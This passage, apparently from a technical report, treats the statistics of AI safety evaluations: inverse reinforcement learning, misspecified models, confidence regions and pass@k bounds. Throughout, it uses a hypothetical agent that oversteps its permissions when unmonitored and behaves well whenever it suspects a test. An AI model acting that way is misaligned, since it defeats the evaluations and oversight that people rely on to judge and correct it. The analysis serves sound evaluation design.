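The argument requires a distance that researchers can compute and an error bound that holds for all feasible rewards at once. Some earlier papers provide neither. According to Metelli and colleagues, those papers compare the sets only against a fixed pair of reference rewards. If one of the references is the true reward, such a bound can give point coverage but not set coverage. Some of those papers also measure distance by how well a policy trained on one reward performs under the other, and this performance depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

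Even with the right distance, researchers must fix a goal's scale before they can exclude it, for instance by requiring its largest absolute reward to be 1. Multiplying a reward by 0.1 leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. The zero reward is always feasible, so with ε = 0.1 the enlarged set contains every reward whose values lie between −0.1 and 0.1. It therefore contains a scaled-down copy of every possible goal, including ones that the agent's behaviour contradicts.

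### Learning from logs

Testers often have only records of past behaviour and cannot try out actions the agent never took. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study this case in *Offline Inverse RL*. They assume one set of logs from the agent and another from a policy that may explore more widely. If neither policy takes some action in a state, testers cannot learn where that action leads, however many logs they have.

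They therefore define two sets. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that make the agent's behaviour optimal under every transition model that fits unlimited logs. The *super-feasible set* contains the rewards that make it optimal under at least one such model, so it is the identified set in Canay and Shaikh's sense. The true feasible set contains the sub-feasible set and is contained in the super-feasible set.

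Suppose the agent in the logs always asks, and asking finishes the task 90% of the time. Overstepping was never observed, so its probability of finishing the task could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If a finished task is again worth 1, asking is certainly optimal when r(ask) − r(overstep) is at least 0.1, and could be optimal when the difference is as low as −0.9. An agent might ask even if r(overstep) is higher than r(ask), because overstepping would have left the task unfinished.

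With finite logs, the algorithm PIRLO allows for sampling error as follows:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the logs and build a confidence set of models around the estimates.
2. For a candidate reward, compute the highest and lowest values that each action could have under the models in this set.
3. Reject the reward if, in some state that the agent visits, even the highest value of the observed action is below the lowest value of an alternative.
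4. Classify the reward as feasible if the lowest value of the observed action is always at least the highest value of every alternative.
5. Leave all other rewards undecided.

With probability at least 1−δ, the algorithm rejects no feasible reward and accepts no infeasible one. The rewards it does not reject therefore form a confidence region with set coverage, without needing to be enlarged. Lazzati and colleagues tried the procedure on highway driving data and suggest using it as a sanity check on rewards that other methods produce.

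The guarantee requires enough logs to show what the agent does in every state it can reach. If the rarest of these states occurs in 1% of episodes, there is about a 5% chance that none of 300 logs includes it. The region also needs more data to reach a given accuracy than an estimate without the guarantee, and the extra term in the bound grows with H⁶.

Lazzati and colleagues found a further limit that applies when the only logs come from the agent itself and it always takes the same action in a given state. Every reward function in the sub-feasible set then gives the observed action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. Testers cannot establish from such logs that the agent gave up something it wanted now for a later benefit, because that depends on where the untaken action would have led. They also cannot rule it out, as the example of asking shows.

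### Agents that fall short of the best

Observing a second agent can help narrow the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an optimal agent together with others that are known to lose at most ξ compared with it. One example is a professional racing driver observed alongside less skilled drivers. In the one-step problem, suppose the optimal agent asks and the second agent oversteps. Then 0 ≤ r(ask) − r(overstep) ≤ ξ, where the lower bound comes from the first agent's behaviour and the upper bound from the second's. If ξ is small, this rules out every reward function under which overstepping is much worse than asking.

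The second agent helps only if it behaves differently from the first and is still nearly as good. It also increases the amount of data needed, because researchers have to estimate its behaviour too, which takes longer if the agent rarely takes some actions. Poiani and colleagues use the largest difference between rewards as their distance, so enlarging their estimate in the same way gives a confidence region. A developer might try to use an earlier version of an AI system as the second agent, but would need to know that both versions have the same reward and how much the earlier one loses under it. Both are hard to know when the reward itself is uncertain. A constant reward would remain in the set regardless, since no agent loses anything under it.

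Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, consider a single agent that may be imperfect. Let J*(r) be the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve under r, and J^E(r) what the observed agent achieves. They call a reward feasible if the loss J*(r) − J^E(r) lies in a known range from L to U. If L is zero, this only adds rewards to those under which the agent is optimal. If L is above zero, the constant reward is excluded, because no behaviour can be suboptimal under it. But this requires knowing that the agent's loss under its true reward is at least L, and a wrong range can exclude the true reward.

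### A score in place of a yes or no

The feasible set becomes impossible to learn when there are very many states. The usual remedy is to describe each state and action by a short list of features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and colleagues prove that even under these assumptions, an algorithm may have to observe the agent's choice at least as many times as there are states.

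The proof uses a one-step problem in which the first of two actions has the same reward θ in every state, and the second has reward zero. If the agent takes the first action everywhere, θ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it takes the second action in just one state, both actions must be equally good, so θ must be 0. Observing the first action in all but one state therefore isn't enough to tell whether the set of possible values is the interval from 0 to 1 or only 0.

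The set changes so abruptly because it excludes a reward function that makes the agent's behaviour slightly suboptimal just as it excludes one that makes it terrible. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, illustrate this with a person who chooses a muffin over a cake and a bad vegetable soup. The true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. One candidate reward function swaps the values of the muffin and the cake. Another gives −1 to both and 1 to the soup. Neither is feasible, but the first is much closer to the truth.

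They propose to grade each candidate by its *non-compatibility*,

C(r) = J*(r) − J^E(r),

the amount that the observed behaviour loses under r. The first candidate scores 0.01 and the second scores 2. The feasible rewards are exactly those with a score of zero, so C is a criterion function for the feasible set, like the one that Chernozhukov and colleagues build from moment inequalities.

Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment without using any particular reward. Given a candidate r, it averages the total reward that r would have assigned to the agent's recorded episodes, which estimates J^E(r). It uses the exploration data to estimate J*(r), and the difference between the two is the estimated score Ĉ(r). With enough data, the error in this score is at most ε for all candidates at once, with probability at least 1−δ. In the linear setting, the number of exploration episodes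 is at most of order

(H⁵d/ε²) · (d + log(1/δ)),

apart from logarithmic factors, and the number of recorded episodes from the agent does not depend on S either.

A feasible reward has a true score of zero, so its estimated score is at most ε whenever this guarantee holds. The set {r : Ĉ(r) ≤ ε} is therefore a confidence region with set coverage at level 1−δ. Any infeasible rewards it contains have a true score of at most 2ε. The set is infinite, but testers can check candidates one at a time without writing it all down.

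The score makes the problem manageable because it doesn't strictly separate optimal from nearly optimal behaviour. It also depends on the reward's scale. The soup lover's reward scores 2, but dividing that reward by 1,000 lowers the score to 0.002. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that a low score cannot identify the true reward any better than the feasible set can. If the muffin eater's reward were 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup, it would also score 0.01, because always eating the muffin doesn't show how somebody ranks the cake and the soup.

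### The distance to language-model agents

None of these bounds, as they stand, comes close to covering a language-model agent. Most apply to *tabular* problems, where every state can be listed. A language-model agent's state includes all the text in its context, and ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10⁵⁰ different texts. Even the 20-state problem above needs at least 78,000 samples in the worst case. AISI's exercise with Mythos 5 had 43 runs, though each contained many steps.

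The linear methods need an amount of data that does not depend on the number of states, but somebody has to supply features in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear. Lazzati and colleagues call these linearity assumptions too strong to apply consistently to real-world problems. Their 2024 paper on large state spaces does not test CATY-IRL empirically. The guarantees also assume that the agent is optimal or that its loss lies in a known range. If this assumption is wrong, the region can be invalid no matter how much data there is.

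A tester could instead describe each run with a handful of states, such as "blocked", "asked" and "finished", and apply the tabular methods to those. The bounds would then be achievable in practice, but they would hold only if the states captured everything that affects the agent's choices and their consequences. Under goal D, the invented agent behaves well whenever it thinks it might be in a test, so representing that goal would require the states to record whether it thinks so.

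## When the assumed link between goals and behaviour is wrong

In the evaluation with 500 runs per condition, the agent overstepped in 2 monitored runs and 18 unmonitored ones. Moment selection with the smaller constant rejected all four goals, so the confidence region was empty. Reporting this as good news would be a mistake, because the region excludes the harmless goals as well as the hazardous ones.

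If the true goal is on the list and its predicted rates are right, a region with 95% point coverage is empty in at most 5% of evaluations. An empty region therefore suggests either bad luck or an error in the list or the rates. (The normal approximation also plays a part here, because an exact test of the runs in U would keep C.)

With the same counts, the worst-case cutoff keeps A, C and D. That does not show the list is right, because a higher cutoff allows a larger misfit.

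### Small regions from a wrong model

Suppose the agent does overstep when nobody is watching, but in only 3.5% of runs. A and D allow at most 2% and C requires at least 5%, so the identified set is empty, but with 500 runs the confidence region usually isn't empty. The table shows the results of moment selection with the smaller constant, assuming the count in M stays at 2.

| Violations in U | Region | Chance |
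|---|---|---|
| 16 or fewer | {A, D} | 42% |
| 17 or 18 | Empty | 19% |
| 19 or more | {C} | 39% |

In about four evaluations out of five, the region contains one or two goals. Slightly more than half of these regions exclude C, the listed goal that most resembles the agent. With 2,000 runs per condition and a similarly low rate in M, the region would be empty about 96% of the time, but few evaluations are that large.

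When the model is wrong, a small region can still look like strong evidence, because informative data produce small regions when the model is right. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, warn that readers may misinterpret a tight confidence set in this way, and that such a set may cover the truth much less often than it should.

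A wrong model can also shrink the identified set itself, so the problem is not only one of sampling. *Misspecification in moment inequality models* (Ponomareva and Tamer, 2011) examines this in a setting that Molinari describes, where researchers fit a straight line to an outcome they know only to lie within an interval. If the true relationship is curved, very few lines may fit between the bounds, even if the bounds are far apart.

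For example, suppose testers assume that an agent's violation rate changes linearly with task length. At each length, they can't score 4% of the runs. They score 0% of all runs as violations for one-hour tasks, 4% for two-hour tasks and 0% for three-hour tasks. The bounds on the three rates are then 0 to 0.04, 0.04 to 0.08, and 0 to 0.04. A line that is at most 0.04 at both ends is at most 0.04 in the middle, where it must also be at least 0.04, so the only line that fits is flat at 0.04.

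The testers would conclude that the rate is exactly 0.04 at every length, including lengths they never tried, even though the data leave each rate uncertain by four percentage points. All of this precision comes from the assumption, which is wrong if the true rate peaks at two hours.

### Testing whether any goal fits

The simplest *specification test* rejects the model if the confidence region is empty. In large samples, its false-alarm rate is at most α but often far lower, which makes it weak at detecting a wrong model. Molinari gives a formula for this rate in a standard problem where several unknown numbers must satisfy a larger number of exact equations. With eight unknowns, ten equations and α = 0.05, a correct model produces an empty region only about once in ten thousand evaluations. The rate is this low because the cutoff allows for all of the sampling error, even though choosing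 the best-fitting values removes most of it.

Bugni, Canay and Shi (2015), in *Specification tests for partially identified models defined by moment inequalities*, instead compare the lowest candidate score with a cutoff designed for that lowest score. Their tests have at least as much power as the simple test in every finite sample. The gain is likely to be small for the invented agent, because choosing among four widely separated goals leaves less room to fit sampling error than choosing eight free numbers.

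They also note that, in large samples, the simple test is more powerful with moment selection than with more conservative cutoffs. A tester who chooses the worst-case cutoff to protect true goals from rejection is therefore less likely to discover that the list is wrong.

Passing a specification test is weak evidence for a model. Andrews and Kwon (2024), in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, found that these tests have relatively low power against a range of wrong models. In the table above, for example, a rate of 3.5% is as far as possible from what any listed goal allows, yet the region is empty in only 19% of evaluations.

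Some errors cannot be detected at any sample size. In *Discussion*, a commentary on recent work about misspecification, Kaido distinguishes *statistical* misspecification, where the model cannot produce the distribution of the data, from *econometric* misspecification, where the model's underlying assumptions are false. A model can be misspecified in the second sense even if it fits the data perfectly.

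If the developer had not thought of goal D, under which the agent behaves well whenever it might be in a test, the region after 59 clean runs in each condition would be {A}. This region would not be empty or look suspicious, and further clean runs would seem to confirm it. But if the agent's goal is D, the region never contains it, whatever its stated coverage.

### Covering the goal that fits least badly

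Other methods cover the *pseudo-true set* instead, without guaranteeing that they cover the truth when the model is wrong. This set contains the candidates with the lowest value of the criterion function in the whole population. If some candidates fit perfectly, it is the same as the identified set. Otherwise, it contains those that fit least badly, so it is never empty.

Andrews and Kwon build confidence sets for this target. Their method, as Kaido and Molinari describe it, relaxes the inequalities by the smallest amount that lets at least one candidate satisfy them all. With 18 and 2 violations, this is 1.68 standard errors, the amount by which goal C violates them. After the relaxation, C just satisfies the inequalities, A and D miss by 0.24, and B misses by more than 14.

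The gap of 0.24 between C and the other two is much smaller than its standard error of about 2. The error is this large because any change in the observed rate in U moves the excesses of A and C in opposite directions. No sensible cutoff would separate the three, so a region that allows for misspecification should contain A, C and D, and would then no longer overstate the precision of the data.

If the true goal is not on the list, though, such a region covers only the listed goal whose predictions come closest to the agent's behaviour in the test. Which goal is closest can depend on the measure used. Suppose the true rate in U is 0.034 and the rate in M is low. The rate in U is 0.014 above the limit of 0.02 for A and D, and 0.016 below the limit of 0.05 for C, so A and D form the pseudo-true set under the smallest-relaxation rule. Kaido and Molinari instead use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,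 a measure of how hard it is to mistake data from one distribution for data from another. By that measure 0.034 is closer to 0.05 than to 0.02, so the pseudo-true set is {C}. The choice of measure therefore determines whether this agent is closest to a harmless goal or a hazardous one.

Stoye's interval in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* applies the idea to a single number with a lower and an upper bound. Suppose testers assume that the violation rate in deployment lies between the rate under monitoring and the rate without it. They find 30 violations in 500 monitored runs and 15 in 500 unmonitored runs. The estimated lower bound is 0.06 and the estimated upper bound is only 0.03, so they are in the wrong order. For 95% coverage, Stoye's method then has three steps:

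1. Move each bound outwards by 1.645 standard errors. This gives an interval from 0.04253 to 0.04255.
2. Average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, and add and subtract 1.96 standard errors of the average. The average is 0.0425, and the interval is 0.030 to 0.055.
3. Report every value that is in either interval, which here means 0.030 to 0.055.

The interval from the first step is far too narrow for 45 violations in 1,000 runs, and slightly different counts would have made it empty. The second step guarantees a minimum length. Neither interval is valid alone, but Stoye proves that together they have the right coverage in large samples when the two estimates are uncorrelated.

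If the testers' assumption is right, the final interval covers the true deployment rate in 95% of evaluations. If the assumption is wrong, the interval covers a weighted average of two test rates, which may not be close to the agent's violation rate in deployment or in any other situation.

Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, study when someone should base a decision on a pseudo-true value, using linear models and setting sampling error aside. They conclude that this makes sense only for people who believe the model's error is as small as the data allow. If the data contradict the model, giving even a tiny weight to a broader view of its possible errors removes the justification. A developer would need the same belief to treat the best-fitting goal as the real one.

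One could instead assume that the model's error has size at most d and keep every candidate whose misfit is at most d. Oddly, the interval for a single unknown then gets shorter as the evidence against the model gets stronger. Its length is proportional to √(d² − m²), where m is the smallest misfit that any candidate achieves. With d = 5, the square root is 4 when m is 3, 3 when m is 4, and zero when m is 5.

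Andrews and colleagues propose intervals whose length grows in proportion to m. These intervals have correct coverage on average, under prior beliefs that treat errors of the same size as equally likely in every direction. Such beliefs are hard to accept for an agent that may be hiding its violations, because if it is, the errors would mostly lie in one direction.

### Reporting each way to repair the model

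A tester can also ask which assumptions would have to change for some goal to fit. Molinari describes Masten and Poirier's *falsification frontier*, the set of smallest relaxations that stop the data from contradicting the model. If the true rates are 0.004 in M and 0.036 in U, there are two such relaxations. Raising the limit for a low rate from 0.02 to 0.036 gives {A, D}, and lowering the limit for a high rate from 0.05 to 0.036 gives {C}. Reporting both shows which limit would have to be wrong for each of these goals to be true.

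Using only part of the data is a poor substitute. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (Li, Kédagni and Mourifié, 2020) proves that, within a certain class of models, every misspecified model has at least two non-empty outer sets that contradict each other, although neither reveals that the model is wrong. Something similar would happen if the invented agent had a high violation rate in M and a low one in U, a combination that none of the four goals allows. A tester who looked only at M would report {B}, and one who looked only at U would report {A, D}.

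In the version published in 2024, Li and colleagues recommend finding every smallest set of assumptions whose removal makes the model fit, then combining the resulting identified sets. Here the tester could drop the predictions for either M or U, so the combined set is {A, B, D}.

### Wrong models of how an agent chooses

Inverse reinforcement learning often assumes that the agent acts optimally, so an agent that takes two different actions in the same state must value them equally. Suppose an agent prefers asking for permission to overstepping, but oversteps by mistake in one run out of a hundred. The set of possible rewards then becomes much smaller, because it includes only rewards under which the two actions are equally good, and it no longer contains the true one.

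A common alternative is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which better actions are more likely but not certain. If g is how much more the agent values asking than overstepping, it oversteps with probability

1/(1 + exp(βg)),

where β measures how consistently the agent follows its preferences. The observed rate of 0.036 in condition U gives βg ≈ 3.3. A researcher who assumes β = 1 will infer g = 3.3, and one who assumes β = 10 will infer g = 0.33. Both will conclude that the agent prefers asking, so the error affects the strength of the preference but not its direction.

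The problem is worse if β changes between conditions. The rate of 0.004 in M gives βg ≈ 5.5. If β is the same in both conditions, the agent dislikes overstepping about 1.7 times as much when somebody is watching, which suggests that its goal depends on monitoring. If monitoring instead makes the agent more careful, β is higher in M and the preference may be the same. We can't tell these explanations apart from the two rates, because the rates depend only on βg.

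Other errors produce a narrow region that excludes the agent's true goal. Suppose an agent can take a shortcut worth x now or wait one step for a reward of 1. The true value of x is 0.8, and the agent values a reward one step away at 0.7 times its full worth, so it takes the shortcut. If x must lie between 0 and 1, the correct inference from this choice is that x is between 0.7 and 1. A researcher who assumes a factor of 0.95 will instead infer that x is between 0.95 and 1, an interval one-sixth as long that excludes the true value. More observations of the same choice would not correct the error.

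Skalse and Abate formally studied errors in the assumed link between goals and behaviour in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and continued this work in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) covers a related error, a wrong assumption about the options open to the agent.

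This last error matters for safety evaluations because it can make an incapable agent look unwilling. If an agent attempts a forbidden step in 40% of runs but only 5% of its attempts succeed, testers who count completed violations will find a rate of about 0.02, which goal A allows. A more capable version with the same goal that succeeds in 80% of attempts would have a rate of 0.32. 300 clean runs put the rate of completed violations below 0.0099, but if only one attempt in ten succeeds, the agent could be attempting the step in nearly 10% of runs. Testers can reduce this problem by counting attempts as violations and by checking, in separate runs where the step is allowed, that the agent can carry it out.

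The agent may also have no single goal that applies everywhere. Training could leave a system with a mix of habits, as Redwood Research's post suggests. Suppose the 500 runs in U came from 50 task templates with 10 runs each, and all 18 violations occurred in two of them. The agent would then overstep in 90% of runs on those two templates and never on the other 48. The overall rate of 0.036 fits neither A nor C, although A describes the agent well on most templates and C describes it well on two.

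When the confidence region is empty, it makes sense to look at where the violations occurred. The developer might then replace the four goals with hypotheses about particular kinds of task. Testing these hypotheses fairly requires new runs, because the developer used the old runs to form them.

### A hypothesis for everything else

A developer could try to complete the list by adding a catch-all hypothesis, E, that the system pursues something else. E allows any violation rate in any condition. The list then always contains a true hypothesis, so the coverage guarantee no longer depends on the developer having thought of every goal, and the region can never be empty.

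The drawback is that no data can reject E, since its excess is zero for any counts. E must also count as hazardous, because it includes systems that behave perfectly in both test conditions and overstep in every deployed run. A developer who adds E can therefore never report a region without hazardous goals.

Dividing E into two parts makes it more useful. E₁ covers every unlisted goal under which the agent oversteps in at least 5% of runs in U, and E₂ covers the rest. The testers can reject E₁ after 59 clean runs in U without knowing anything else about the goals it contains. E₂ stays in the region alongside D because it allows a rate of zero in both conditions.

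To restrict E₂, the developer needs a further assumption, for instance that the violation rate in deployment is at most twice the rate in U. After 300 clean runs in U, the deployment rate would then be below about 0.02 with 95% confidence, whatever the agent's goal. But this assumption simply rules out D, and no number of runs in M or U can test it.

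## Separating sampling uncertainty from identification uncertainty

After 30 clean runs in each condition, the confidence region for the invented agent was {A, C, D}. A developer who sees only the region cannot tell that more clean runs would remove hazardous goal C but not hazardous goal D.

### Sorting the goals that survive

The testers can separate the two cases in four steps:

1. Estimate the identified set by treating the observed violation rates as exact. Two clean records give {A, D}.
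2. Compute the confidence region, which here is {A, C, D}.
3. For each hazardous goal in the region, ask whether unlimited runs of the same evaluation would reject it if the observed rates were the true ones. They would reject C, which is not in the estimated set, but not D.
4. Compare the rates that each hazardous goal allows with those that the harmless goals allow.

The fourth step is needed because the first step's estimate may be wrong. Even after 30 clean runs, the true rate in U could be 0.05, in which case further runs would support C. No rate in U fits both C and A, so enough runs will rule out at least one of them, but no number of runs can separate D from A.

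Sometimes no goal fits the observed rates exactly, for example when two conditions show 2 and 18 violations in 500 runs each. The first step then needs some tolerance, such as the loose level set that Chernozhukov and colleagues use.

A report on the 30 clean runs could list the hazardous goals like this:

| Hazardous goal in the region | Fits the observed rates? | Allowed rates shared with A | Why it survives | What could remove it |
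|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | No | None in U | Sampling uncertainty | More clean runs in U |
| D | Yes | All, in both conditions | Identification uncertainty | A new kind of condition, or an assumption |

The report should also state the number of runs, the coverage probability, and whether the coverage is for each goal or for the whole set. For C, it can state that 59 clean runs are needed if the testers fixed the number in advance, or 73 with the betting method.

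A new condition helps rule out D only if D predicts more violations there than A does. The developer could instead rule out D by assumption, for instance by capping the deployment rate at twice the rate in U. It is best to report the region with and without such an assumption, so that a reader who rejects it can see which goals it excludes.

### Why one interval is not enough

Suppose one team of testers makes 130 runs, scores them all and finds 5 violations. The exact 95% interval for the violation rate is 0.013 to 0.088. A second team makes 1,000 runs, finds 19 violations and cannot score 50 of the runs, as in the earlier example. Its interval is 0.012 to 0.087.

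The two intervals are almost the same, but the teams should do different things next. With ten times as many runs and the same shares of violations and unscored runs, the first team's interval would shrink to about 0.029 to 0.050, while the second team's would shrink only to about 0.016 to 0.074. The second team would do better to find a way to score its 50 unscored runs.

Biostatisticians have proposed reporting the two parts separately. Molenberghs, Kenward and Goetghebeur (2001) distinguished *imprecision* due to finite sampling from *ignorance* due to incomplete data. Using data from Slovenia's 1991 independence plebiscite, they showed that fitting one model of the missing answers and then a single alternative can be misleading. Vansteelandt, Goetghebeur and colleagues (2006), in *Ignorance and Uncertainty Regions as Inferential Tools in a Sensitivity Analysis*, developed the statistical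 theory. They report an estimated ignorance region together with a larger uncertainty region that adds the sampling error.

Their example is a survey of HIV among pregnant women near Nairobi. Of 787 blood samples, 52 tested positive, 699 tested negative and 36 had no result. The ignorance region therefore runs from 0.066 (52/787) to 0.112 (88/787). Extending each end by 1.645 standard errors gives an uncertainty region of about 0.052 to 0.130 for the true rate. The 36 missing results account for more than half of the uncertainty region's length.

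Assuming that at most a quarter of the missing samples were positive would narrow the ignorance region to between 0.066 and 0.078. The survey data cannot test this assumption, so Vansteelandt and colleagues make the assumed range part of the region's definition.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, writes that identification problems are often the main difficulty in empirical research. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, and says that scientific and public rewards for strong conclusions encourage them. The second team would show incredible certitude if it simply dropped the 50 unscored runs.

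### Many tasks with a few attempts at each

Evaluations often consist of many tasks with several attempts at each, so testers can enlarge them by adding tasks or attempts. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) prove that for some questions, adding tasks cannot replace adding attempts.

They assume that each task has its own probability p that an attempt succeeds, and that attempts at the same task are independent. The value of p varies between tasks. The chance that k attempts at a randomly chosen task all fail is

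R(k) = E[(1−p)^k].

The chance of at least one success, 1 − R(k), is called *pass@k* and is a common measure of coding and mathematical ability. In a safety evaluation, a "success" could be a violation, and R(k) would be the chance that k runs of a task contain no violations.

Suppose testers try each task once and learn, from an unlimited number of tasks, that exactly one run in 1,000 contains a violation. Because they try each task only once, two different possibilities would produce these same data. Every task might have a violation rate of 0.001, in which case 1,000 runs of a randomly chosen task have a 63% chance of containing at least one violation. Or one task in 1,000 might always cause a violation while the others never do, in which case that chance is only 0.1%.

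A second attempt at each task would distinguish them, but other pairs would remain. To see why, consider the probability of c successes in n attempts:

E[C(n, c)·p^c·(1−p)^(n−c)],

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c attempts out of n. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of p up to pⁿ. The data therefore depend only on the first n *moments* of p, which are the averages E[p], E[p²] and so on up to E[pⁿ]. Multiplying out (1−p)^k gives powers up to p^k. If k is at most n, the data determine R(k). If k is larger than n, R(k) also depends on higher moments, which the first n restrict but usually do not determine.

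Singh and Singh's theorem states that for every k above n, there are two distributions of p that give the same probability for every count of successes in n attempts but different values of R(k). One of their constructions is easy to check for n = 3. In the first distribution, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, half the tasks have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.25 under both distributions, and the probabilities of the other counts also match. But 100 attempts all fail with probability 0.0099 under the first and about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ under the second.

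There are exceptions. For example, if an unlimited number of tasks produced no successes, p would have to be zero for essentially every task, so R(k) would be 1 for every k.

### What 16 attempts leave open

To measure this problem, Singh and Singh used a public dataset from Brown and colleagues, who had made 10,000 attempts at each of more than a hundred problems in each collection. They treated the observed success rate on each problem as its true rate. From these rates they calculated what testers would learn from only n attempts per problem if they had unlimited problems of the same kind. They then found the lowest and highest values of R(1000) consistent with that information. These ranges therefore don't include sampling error from having few problems.

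The table gives the results for two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on two sets of math problems (MATH and GSM8K) and one set of programming problems (CodeContests).

| Problems and model | R(1000) from 10,000 attempts | Range with n = 16 | Range with n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 0.067 | 0.0009 to 0.168 | 0.066 to 0.068 |
| MATH, 70B | 0.031 | 0.00003 to 0.076 | 0.031 to 0.032 |
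| GSM8K, 70B | 0.0021 | 0.0021 to 0.0048 | 0.0021 |
| CodeContests, 70B | 0.713 | 0.503 to 0.775 | 0.713 |

With 16 attempts, the highest possible value is about 1.5 times the lowest for CodeContests and over 2,600 times the lowest for the larger model on MATH. With 64 attempts, all four ranges are narrow, even though 64 is far below 1,000.

The width of such a range is hard to predict because it depends on both the hard problems and the easy ones. Problems with success rates between about 1/k and 1/n can widen it, because n attempts usually miss the successes and k attempts usually find one. In GSM8K, all of R(1000) comes from one such problem, with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, but the result is almost exact with n = 64. All the other problems have success rates above 0.2, so the counts separate them clearly from the hard one. In a test with invented success rates, Singh and Singh changed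 only the easy problems, and the relative width of the range still varied by a factor of 28 with 16 attempts and by more than 10¹⁶ with 64. Testers therefore have to compute the range from the full distribution of counts.

Researchers often extrapolate by assuming a shape for the distribution of p. A common choice is the beta distribution, which, fitted to the data for n = 64, gives a forecast of about 0.00001 for R(1000) on GSM8K. A separate estimate from the 10,000 attempts, which allows for sampling error, is 0.0021 (95% interval 0.0009 to 0.0038). On each of the other three sets, the forecast is above the top of its 95% interval, by 4.5% to 29%. Singh and Singh want readers to see how much of the precision of such forecasts comes from the assumed shape, though they do not reject the forecasts.

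Even 10,000 attempts leave some of this uncertainty. The larger model never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. If its success rate on those problems is exactly zero, R(1000) is 0.713. A standard adjustment that gives each problem a small positive rate lowers R(1000) to 0.678.

### A bound for a limited number of tasks

The ranges above assume unlimited tasks. For a limited number, Singh and Singh give a bound that has exact coverage but uses only the share of tasks without any success in n attempts. The true value of this share is R(n). Let [a, b] be its Clopper–Pearson interval at the chosen confidence level. Then, with at least the same confidence and for any k of at least n,

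a^(k/n) ≤ R(k) ≤ b.

To prove this, let X = (1−p)ⁿ, so that R(n) is the average of X and R(k) is the average of X^(k/n). Since X is between 0 and 1, raising it to a power of at least 1 cannot make it larger, so R(k) is at most R(n). By Jensen's inequality, the average of X^(k/n) is at least the average of X, raised to the power k/n, so R(k) is at least R(n)^(k/n). The interval [a, b] contains R(n) with the stated probability, and both inequalities hold whenever it does.

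The bound is very loose. Singh and Singh simulated evaluations of the 8B model with 128 MATH problems and 16 attempts at each, and the median interval for R(1000) ran from about 10⁻³⁸ to 0.417. Only part of this width comes from sampling error. Even if the testers knew the exact value of R(16), 0.331, the formula would give a range from about 10⁻³⁰ to 0.331. The sharp range, which uses the probabilities of all the counts, ends at 0.168. At the upper end, ignoring the other counts therefore adds 0.163, and having only 128 problems adds 0.086. A method that uses all the counts and accounts for sampling error should give a shorter interval, but Singh and Singh have not implemented one.

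They recommend making at least k attempts at each task to measure pass@k directly. When k is larger than the number of attempts per task, a report should state the exact target and the sampling design, and give either the range that would remain with unlimited tasks or a finite-sample confidence region. It should present any forecast from an assumed distribution separately, along with how well that forecast predicted held-out data.

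The theorem applies when testers add new tasks and keep the number of attempts at each fixed. If they care only about a fixed list of tasks, they can make more attempts at each and learn every success rate as precisely as they like, so the uncertainty about R(k) is sampling uncertainty. A report that separates the two kinds of uncertainty therefore has to specify whether adding runs means adding new tasks or making more attempts at the same ones.

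### Rare violations over many deployed runs

Suppose testers run an agent 10 times on each of 1,000 tasks and see at least one violation on 20 tasks. They want to know the chance of at least one violation if a customer runs one such task 1,000 times. If exactly 98% of all tasks stay clean for 10 runs, the bound puts this chance between 2% and 87%. Using the exact 95% confidence interval for that percentage instead widens the range to between 1.2% and 96%. Testing more tasks would narrow the range towards 2% to 87%, but no further.

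The low end corresponds to a few tasks that always cause violations, and the high end to a rate of about 0.002 on every task. The number of violations on each task could help distinguish the two. Ten violations out of ten on each of the 20 tasks would suggest the first, and a single violation on each would suggest the second. A tester who records only whether a task ever produced a violation loses this information.

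If each of the 1,000 deployed runs is a new task, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − (1 − E[p])^1000. This depends only on the average violation rate E[p], which we can identify from one attempt per task, so only sampling uncertainty is left. Real deployments may include many different tasks, some of which recur thousands of times.

A clean record leaves a lot of sampling uncertainty as well. If all n attempts at each of N tasks are clean, a one-sided version of the bound gives R(k) ≥ 0.05^(k/(nN)) with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean runs in total, the chance of a violation could be as high as 26% over 100 further runs of one task and 95% over 1,000. To bring this upper limit down to 5%, testers need about 58 clean runs for every deployed run.

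### Systems that choose among many outputs

Some AI systems generate several candidate outputs and use the one that a scoring program ranks highest. Suppose the office agent writes plans this way and 1% of its plans overstep its permissions. An agent that chooses the best of 100 plans will overstep in 63% of runs if the scorer always ranks the overstepping plans highest, and almost never if it always ranks them lowest. Testing single plans gives a more precise estimate of the 1%, but doesn't show how the scorer ranks those plans.

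Fitas (2026), in *The geometry of AI validation*, calculates how much remains unknown when testers know a system's exact reliability for every number of candidates up to m. If the chosen output is correct exactly half the time for every number from 1 to 10, then by his formula the reliability with 100 candidates could still be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. In data on one code-writing model, the reliabilities for 1 to 8 candidates were compatible with values from 0.186 to 0.992 for 100 candidates, and the actual value was 0.715.

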